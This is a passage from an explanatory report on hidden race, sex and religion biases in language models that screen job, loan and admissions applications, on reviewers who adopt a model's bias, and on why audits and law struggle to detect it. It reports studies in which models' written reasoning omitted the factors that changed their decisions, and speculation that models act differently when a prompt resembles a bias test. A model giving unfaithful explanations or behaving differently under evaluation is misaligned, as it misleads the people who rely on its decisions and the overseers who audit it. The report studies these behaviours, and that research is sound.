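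With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed in place. In every case, the gaps favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

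The gaps were hard to predict from the prompt. When leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could answer only yes or no, details about Meta in the prompt produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10%.

Part of the explanation may be that a slight preference changes the outcome only for applicants near the threshold. Suppose a model scores Black applicants 0.02 higher than identical white applicants. If it accepts nearly everyone with basic qualifications, perhaps 1 applicant in 100 is close enough to the threshold for 0.02 to matter, and the interview rates differ by one percentage point. Under a stricter standard, perhaps 10 in 100 are that close, and the gap grows to ten percentage points. This can't fully explain the gaps, since they also depended on the company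 details and the form of the answer.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks took résumés with no names and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. This ordinary detail acted as a proxy for race, as some details in training data do. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white.

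Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. They recorded a model's internal activity on texts about Black people and about white people, and took the difference between the two averages. For each new résumé, they moved the activity along the direction of that difference to the midpoint between the averages, which removed much of the information that separated the groups. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, although one model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge exam. The method also reduced the gap between colleges, although it used no information about them, which is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges. But an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't alter its internal activity, and the method requires someone to know which groups to correct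 for.

### Reasons that omit what changed the decision

The models' explanations did not reveal these gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had another language model review it, and found no case where race or sex was given as a reason. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed. Its reasoning mentioned neither for any of these résumés.

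That experiment could find only biases the researchers had thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They grouped applications by similarity and gave 30 varied examples to a language model, which proposed factors that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style. The model did not see any decisions, so it could not choose factors to fit them.

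For each factor, a language model then wrote two versions of an application, one that added or emphasised the factor and one that removed it. Another model discarded factors if the edits changed too much else in the application. The model under test made a decision on each version and wrote out its reasoning.

Arcuschin and colleagues compared the decisions with McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and gives both versions the same decision in 900. In 65 of the remaining pairs it accepts only the version that mentions the factor, and in 35 it accepts only the other. The acceptance rates then differ by 30 in 1,000, or three percentage points. If the factor made no difference, the 100 pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 less than 1%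 of the time. Because the researchers tested many factors, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a 65–35 split would not be statistically significant.

Paired applications make small gaps much easier to detect. An auditor who compares separate groups of real applicants needs about 4,300 people in each group to confirm a difference between selection rates of 50% and 47%. With paired applications, about 870 pairs are enough if the two decisions differ in one pair in ten, as in this example.

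A factor that changed decisions counted as an unverbalized bias if the model cited it in no more than 30% of its reasoning about the flipped pairs. Repeating that an applicant was Hindu did not count as citing religion, but writing that religion was "not a factor" did. The 30% limit allowed for errors by the language model that checked the reasoning, so an "unverbalized" bias may still appear in some explanations.

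To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular factors. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It also correctly excluded all 40 cases in which they had told the model to state its bias.

In one loan application, adding a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the applicant's finances were identical in both versions. In one version, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as too serious a concern, and in the other it wrote that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have seemed sensible on its own. One changed decision proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of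 its responses to the pairs where its decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on three tasks. The table counts the models that had an unverbalized bias of each kind.

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured Black or other minority applicants | Other factors favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models | 5 models | Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models | 2 models | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
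| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models | 4 models | None |

Most of the gaps were between two and six percentage points. None of the unverbalized biases favoured men or white applicants.

The counts of unverbalized biases leave out biases that a model stated. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases partly because it mentioned race and sex so often. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning these factors makes Grok's reasoning easier to check without making its decisions fairer. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, but a reader could not tell from the text whether the background had affected the decision.

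### Why one score cannot describe a model's bias

Kline and colleagues found that employers in the United States contacted applicants with white names slightly more often than those with Black names. Many recent tests of language models have found small preferences in the opposite direction. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found a preference for women even with Japanese-style résumés and prompts. They gave each of 60 résumés 12 male and 12 female names, and the versions with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a statistically significant preference. Telling the models to ignore sex made little difference. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the résumés.

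Nobody has established why these preferences exist. A common suggestion is that training on human feedback overcorrects for prejudice against women and minorities in the original training text. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page might be responsible, but the gaps remained when they deleted it.

The direction of bias can also change from one question to the next. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models whether to hire a candidate and, separately, what to pay. On average the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was small, under three cents on the dollar across all industries. Still, someone who audited only the hiring decisions would have concluded that the models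 favoured women.

The same difficulty arises with race, because models that favour Black names may penalise AAE. Suppose a model accepts applicants with Black names 3 percentage points more often than others, but accepts anyone who writes in AAE 5 points less often. If half of the Black applicants write in AAE, the average effect on Black applicants is a gain of half a point. An audit by race would find almost nothing, even though the model lowers the acceptance rate by 2 points for Black applicants who write in AAE and raises it by 3 points for the rest.

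No study described here measured both effects on the same job applications, so these numbers are only an illustration. But Arcuschin and colleagues' results suggest that the two effects could occur together. Gemma 3 12B favoured African American names in hiring, and in lending it favoured applicants who wrote formally or had better English. A preference for formal writing could disadvantage many of the same people, although formal writing is not the same as standard dialect.

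### Faulty comparisons and legitimate preferences

A counterfactual test shows the effect of race or religion only if the edit changes nothing else. But a name can also suggest a person's age or social class, and colleges differ in reputation as well as racial make-up. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors, but some odd edits passed it. The applicant in the loan example had the Hispanic-sounding name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation, so the model may have reacted to this unusual combination.

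The direction of a bias can also depend on context. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the preference for women only in hiring for software engineering, a field with relatively few women. Hoffstedde and colleagues found the same preference for doctors, nurses, finance managers and secretaries, so a single occupation is less likely to explain it. Similar results from different résumés, models and languages are also hard to attribute to one faulty edit, but all of these experiments could share a weakness if names signal more than sex or race.

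Measuring a preference well does not show whether it is legitimate. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that language models work by learning uneven patterns. An employer also wants a screening model to prefer some applicants to others. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave users to judge whether a shift is unfair. In their test, a model preferred Spanish speakers, which would make sense for many jobs. But the job description did not mention languages, and a follow-up suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture.

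Some people would defend a small advantage for Black job applicants as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. A preference based on religion is harder to defend when two loan applications contain the same financial details. An employer who wanted to compensate Black applicants would have to choose that policy, decide how large the advantage should be and apply it consistently. The preferences that Karvonen and Marks found appeared or vanished when someone reworded the prompt, so they met none of these conditions.

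### Newer models and recognisable tests

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The newest model in the hiring tests above is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Developers publish some bias results in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports results similar to those of its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity, and Anthropic's *claude fable 5* reports the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These results don't show whether the newer models have hidden preferences in hiring, because GPT-4 also did well on standard bias questions but still gave Black candidates the secretarial jobs.

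A model might also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test of bias. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the models they tested may have favoured women by overcompensating when they detected a risk of giving a biased answer. Apsel and Jones's results are consistent with this. Reasoning reduced stereotypes most when the words linked race with guilt, a widely known prejudice, and least when they were about skin tone or weight, for which words such as "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses. The company details in Karvonen and Marks's prompts may also have made the prompts look less like a test.

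None of these experiments measured whether a model had recognised what the researchers were testing, and each result has other possible explanations. To find out, researchers would need to vary how much a prompt resembles a bias test while keeping the applicants and the hiring standard the same. Until they do, an employer can learn more by running paired versions of its own applications through its exact hiring prompt than by relying on a model's score on a public test.

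## Why human reviewers miss bias and adopt it

As a simpler safeguard than paired applications, many employers have a person review the model's output before anyone acts on it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Such a review removes a bias only if the reviewer notices a pattern, judges it to be bias and decides differently from the model. A recruiter may not notice that a shortlist is mostly men, may notice but assume that mostly men applied, or may suspect the model and approve its list anyway because checking would take an afternoon.

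### Noticing a pattern

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether ordinary people notice skewed data when they are shown it. In three online experiments, they showed 769 participants a prototype system for reading emotions from faces, along with photos from its training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, one race was missing, so participants might see only white faces, both happy and sad. The third added the reverse of each arrangement and a set with no link between race and emotion. For this experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. In all three experiments, they asked participants whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

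Most participants saw no bias in the training photos, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants in the third experiment were more likely to see it, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Most people began to suspect a problem only when the system misclassified Black faces but not white ones. They then judged the system by those mistakes and ignored the training photos.

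Labelling mistakes are easier to spot than a skewed set of photos because each mistake is wrong by itself, while every label in a skewed set can be correct. To notice the bias, a viewer has to compare the two categories, see that race and emotion go together, and work out what a model would learn from that. The researchers' question can't show which step failed, since someone could have seen that the sad faces were all Black without realising that this would affect the system.

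These participants could see when the system had misread a smile, but a recruiter usually can't see whether a rejection was wrong, because the rejected applicant never does the job. She would have to notice uneven selection rates instead. At 30 applications a week, she would need about four years to collect the 6,400 needed to confirm a gap between selection rates of 10% and 8%, even if she kept a perfect count.

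### Judging the pattern to be bias

People who do learn of a gap may object to it less when a program caused it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked people about companies whose hiring discriminated by sex. Participants were less outraged, and less likely to hold the company legally liable, when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. Bigman and colleagues suggest that this could weaken collective action against discrimination. Knowing more about AI did not remove the difference in a sample of over 150 Norwegian tech workers.

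People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates, probably because they connect discrimination with a prejudiced motive and don't attribute one to software. Participants' outrage rose when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the algorithm, although the women it rejected would lose the same jobs whoever wrote it.

In *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) showed participants the decisions of algorithms trained on the participants' own choices. People saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical, and were more willing to correct the algorithm's decisions. However, they saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's. People therefore seem to be blind to their own bias rather than especially alert to bias in algorithms.

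Both findings can be true because Bigman and colleagues measured how angry people were about discrimination they already knew of, while Celiktutan and colleagues measured whether people saw bias at all. A manager could recognise a bias more readily in a program than in herself and still be less angry about it than if a colleague had shown it. Celiktutan and colleagues' finding is good news for human review only while the reviewer thinks of the output as the program's. Once she has approved a shortlist, it is partly her own decision, and she may examine it less critically.

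### How closely people follow biased advice

Wilson and colleagues measured how reviewers respond to biased recommendations. They recruited American adults online and showed them a job description and five résumés from men. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick more from one group than the other.

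Each participant did this first without advice and then three times with what looked like AI recommendations. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but they based the moderate level on how three real language models ranked the résumés. Unlike the chatbots in the hiring tests above, those models favoured white candidates. Other participants saw equally strong bias in the opposite direction. After exclusions, the data covered 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

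| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

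Participants matched moderate bias in the AI's advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. For low-paid jobs, they followed severely biased advice about 85% of the time. Their choices for these jobs were closer to an even split with neutral advice (54% picked more white candidates) than with no advice (41%), but chance could explain that difference.

A participant who followed the severe bias interviewed both white candidates and one of the other two, so the 90% does not mean that nine in ten interviews went to white candidates. If 90% of participants do this and the rest do the reverse, each white candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio for moderate bias is 0.71, so even that bias would fail the four-fifths rule after human review. Without advice, the ratio is about 1.

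Participants had little reason to resist the advice. The four candidates were about equally good, so using the advice to break a tie didn't make any single choice a mistake. Each person also saw only two biased sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers readily follow biased advice when they have no other basis for choosing, but not that they knowingly approve discrimination. In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), which Wilson and colleagues describe, people relied less on advice that favoured German or Turkish candidates once they noticed the bias.

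People who thought little of the AI's advice could still be influenced by it. Among participants who called it unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes (favouring white men for well-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones) changed choices by about 4 percentage points, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of smaller groups. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar stereotype but miss a bias they don't expect. If so, reviewers would struggle to notice the preferences for women and minority applicants that many recent chatbots show.

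Most participants were not professional recruiters. Many had a little hiring experience, but it made no detectable difference to how they chose. Professional recruiters might do better, because they know the job and are accountable for the people they hire, or worse, because many of them read far more than five résumés in one sitting.

### Following advice that is visibly wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence in front of us contradicts it. A hiring task can't measure it well, because nobody can prove that a choice between equal candidates was wrong. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with a right answer. They showed 169 psychology students 60 images of imaginary tissue, each a grid of dark and light cells. The students used a simple rule about which colour was more common to decide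 whether each patient had a disease.

Half of the students also saw advice from a supposed AI. Its advice was correct for 50 images and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten images, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other images, so the wrong advice caused the extra errors. Still, students with the AI rejected its wrong advice more often than they followed it.

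Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not prevent this. In a later experiment with 197 adults, 81% said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, yet participants misclassified more than a third of the critical images while they were using it. To know when to overrule a system, a reviewer has to notice that it is always wrong about one kind of case, which is harder than noticing that it is sometimes wrong. A recruiter may likewise know that her software makes mistakes without suspecting that most of them affect one group.

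Even a little extra work can discourage people from overruling a system. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI beforehand caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic trait. Many workplaces also make disagreeing with a system more work than agreeing, for example by asking reviewers for a written reason only when they reject a recommendation.

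Expertise may not solve the problem either. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations about mental health emergencies strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, although people without the advice made unbiased decisions. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) gives other examples. When 50 professional readers of mammograms used a computer aid, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers. In another experiment, false asking prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment. Six readers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Requarth concedes that nobody has tracked scientists who use AI in their own field over time. But the agents' denials suggest that asking reviewers whether a model has influenced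 them is unreliable.

### Bias that outlasts the advice

In two further experiments, Vicente and Matute had participants work with the AI for a while and then alone, to test whether reviewers only copy a model's advice. If they do, an employer could end the model's influence by switching it off.

In the first, with 199 people, the AI group misclassified 35% of the critical images with the AI's advice and 18% after the advice stopped. A group that never had advice misclassified 6% and then 5%. The AI group also tended to apply the AI's error to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second, people who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical images with it and then 33% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who started alone misclassified 7%, then 37% once they had the AI's advice, so practising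 first did not protect them.

Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have needed time to start paying attention again. The images had nothing to do with social groups, and the unassisted phase followed within minutes, so these results don't show whether a recruiter would still favour one group a month after her company dropped a biased tool.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found similar learning in other tasks. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They judged 53% of the sets to be sad, although the true figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. Another 50 people then judged new sets, saw the network's answer to each and could change their own.

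Before they interacted with the network, this second group called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61.4% sad. This counts only their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not just copying it. When other participants did the same task with human partners, whose answers were less biased, their answers did not shift significantly.

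People also gave more weight to answers they believed came from a machine. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 17% when the researchers told them the network was a person. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with human partners, and in 32% when the researchers presented those partners as an AI.

In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One program gave estimates about 25 points too high, and people's own estimates rose by about 2 points after 30 trials with it. Another program was always correct and made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. Working with a model can therefore make reviewers more accurate or more biased, depending on the model, and they can't easily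 tell which is happening.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Before seeing these images, 100 participants viewed sets of six people who differed in race and sex, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man in 32% of trials. Participants who then saw the generated images chose white men significantly more often, while those who saw abstract patterns did not. This task is closer to hiring than the one with coloured cells, but guessing who holds a job is different from deciding who should get it.

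AI suggestions can have the same effect while people write. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,485 people write a short essay on standardised tests in education. Some participants got autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position in the suggestions, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, and it was larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list.

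A second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded opinions weeks before the essay and found similar shifts on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These were political opinions, not judgments about applicants, and the researchers measured the shifts only once, soon after the writing. But a manager who drafts staff appraisals with such a tool could plausibly adopt the view of an employee expressed in its suggestions.

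### Training and warnings

Some employers already use implicit association tests, the sorting tests that Bai and colleagues adapted for language models, to make staff aware of their own biases. Wilson and colleagues had half of their participants take one before reading the résumés and half afterwards. The order affected how choices differed between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but no direct comparison between the two orders was statistically significant. The paper therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job by 13%.

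The effect, if real, also extended beyond biased advice, as people who took the test first seemed to lean away from stereotypes in general. This would partly offset the bias of a model that favours white men for well-paid jobs, but add to the bias of a model that already favours Black candidates for them.

Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased even though they always gave their own answer before seeing the model's. So reviewers may still adopt a model's bias if they form their own view first, which is another common suggestion, though doing so probably reduces simple copying.

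The evidence on warnings conflicts. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their tissue task with different messages about the AI. In the first experiment, they told some people that 20% of its recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct, which is the same information. In the other two, they used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

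| Experiment | Message | Errors on critical images, with AI | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

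Every message was associated with fewer errors, but the evidence for some of these differences is weak. In the later trials with the AI in the first experiment, people who saw "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who saw no message, but not significantly better than those who saw "80% correct". In the third experiment, the warning barely helped people while they had the AI. Once they no longer had it, warned people did not make significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, whereas unwarned people did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the lasting benefit is uncertain.

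In the autocomplete study, telling participants about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warning people that a model is biased can reduce its influence without removing it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and it openly tried to correct them. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers first warned people that the model was biased against their own political party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. A notice that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured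 had less effect than this warning.

The results may conflict because a warning works when people can act on it. In the tissue task, a wary participant could look again at the cells and find the right answer. In the ChatGPT study, participants knew which direction to resist and had a partisan reason to do so, and those who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. In the autocomplete study, participants had no correct answer about the death penalty to check against, and the suggestions influenced them partly through sentences they wrote themselves. But the studies differ in many other ways, and no one has varied these features within a single task. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Vicente and Matute used the same warning in two experiments and found a clear benefit while people were using the AI in one, but almost none in the next.

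If this explanation is right, a general warning about bias will do little to help a recruiter, because when two résumés are similar she has no right answer to check the software's scores against. A specific warning, such as that the software scores women's résumés too low, might help her more. But her employer would have to measure the bias before writing that warning, and could then correct the software instead.

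Warnings can also make people distrust good advice. ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most academic economists hold, so the people who resisted them more kept more of their misconceptions. A recruiter who discounted all her software's recommendations would avoid its bias but also lose the benefit of the good ones.

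## Why audits and the law often fail to find bias

An employer has to measure bias in its screening software before correcting it, and may not have the records to do so. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs a record of every decision, including rejections, and each applicant's group. Comparing error rates also requires outcomes, such as who went on to do well in the job. To find out what caused a gap, the auditor needs the model, with the threshold and settings the employer uses.

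| What an auditor needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Every decision, including rejections | The employer, or the vendor that runs its hiring website |
| Later outcomes | The employer, but only for people it hired |
| Each person's race, sex, age or disability | The applicants, and sometimes the employer |
| The model, its threshold and its settings | The vendor has the model, and the employer may choose the settings |

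Most employers rent the software that scores applicants. They get the scores, but under the contract the vendor may keep the model, the training data and its own test results. The vendor may see one person's applications to fifty employers, but it rarely learns how the people those employers hired performed. Privacy law restricts what employers and vendors can do with applicants' personal records, so neither can simply give everything to an outside researcher.

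### An agency that could not inspect its own system

The audit *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through a whole hiring process. Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, finds candidates for employers. An analyst turns each vacancy into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then interviews and hires. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

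Much of the evidence was missing. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how TalentClue matches and ranks people. Analysts could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, or whom a search left out. About 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender, and none included skills or work experience.

The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours.

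| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap between the sexes was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. People over 55 did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them. An impact ratio would not reveal their absence, because it compares only people in the data.

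The audit could not show what caused these gaps. The men may have had more relevant experience, the platform may have ranked women lower, or the analysts may have preferred men. One person can also appear in many pairings, so the statistical tests may make the gaps look more certain than they are. The agency learned that it probably had a problem with better-paid and full-time jobs, but it did not learn which part of the process to fix.

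### Trade secrets and the burden of proof

Missing evidence matters in court because the person who claims discrimination has to prove much of the case. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded Black applicants more often. The Court ruled that such requirements could be illegal even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

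Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would work as well and cause less disparity.

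*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains why claimants find it so hard to prove that an alternative exists when the practice is an AI model. A rejected applicant can't afford to train a rival model. If she asks for the training data or access to the model, the company can refuse on the grounds that these are trade secrets and that sharing them would violate other people's privacy. Getting either is even harder if she has sued the employer but an outside vendor owns them.

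Cen and colleagues propose that claimants should only have to prove that a better model could exist, not build one. A claimant would train as few as seven small models on a sample of the company's data, then use a formula to estimate how far a model as large as the disputed one could narrow the gap in selection rates without performing worse. The company would still have to provide the sample and disclose roughly how large its model and training set are. The researchers tested the formula only on artificial data, so nobody knows whether a court would find its estimates persuasive.

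### When nobody has recorded race

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) says that most institutions that run audits have incomplete demographic data. Some institutions never asked for it, others have inconsistent records, and some people decline to answer. Employers may also fear that asking about race will look like evidence that they used it in their decisions. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race for most loans other than mortgages.

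Federal data on American workplaces are shrinking too. For 60 years, tens of thousands of companies have had to send the EEOC an annual report on the demographic make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the agency moved to end the requirement, and Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that it voted to do so on 8 December. The reports count employees rather than applicants, so they can't show whom a model rejected, but they could help enforcers decide which companies to examine.

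Tomar tested whether missing demographic data change an audit's recommendation. Using US census survey data, he compared several ways of making a model fairer and chose the best by a fixed rule. Hiding some or all of the demographic data from these methods changed the choice in 37% of cases, but rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed it in 54%. The test may understate the effect of missing data, because Tomar still used everyone's true group to measure the gaps between groups, which an auditor with missing data can't do.

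The experiment also showed that an audit that reports only the gaps in error rates between groups can show an improvement when accuracy has fallen. One method narrowed the gaps by using different thresholds for different groups, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

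Auditors who lack data on race often estimate it. They start with census figures on the racial makeup of people who share a surname, then adjust for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that she is Black are (0.40 × 3) to (0.60 × 1), or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surnames and addresses are unrelated.

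Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a job, and the auditor labels the race of 80% of each group correctly. The true selection rates are 45% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants.

| | True race | Labels with random mistakes | Labels based on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, among people labelled Black | 45% | 48% | 40% |
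| Selected, among people labelled white | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Random mistakes mix the two groups and pull their selection rates towards each other, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. The last column assumes that the employer's model selects 40% of applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods and 65% from mostly white ones, whatever their race. An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood then measures the gap between neighbourhoods, which is wider than the gap between races.

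Keeping the probabilities instead of turning them into labels can reduce the first problem, but the second can remain. Knowing the true race of even a small sample of people helps. However, the study of US tax audits described earlier had such a sample and could still give only a wide range for the racial gap.

### European limits on sensitive data

European Union law treats data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, and forbids organisations from using it unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover data on sex or age, so a European auditor can compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another.

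The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They could do this only if it was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Developers had to control access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them after correcting the bias. But an employer that uses such a system is more likely than the developer to hold applicants' records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to users of high-risk systems. Applicants would still not have to provide sensitive data, so some would be missing.

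### New York City's audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that they use the tool. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

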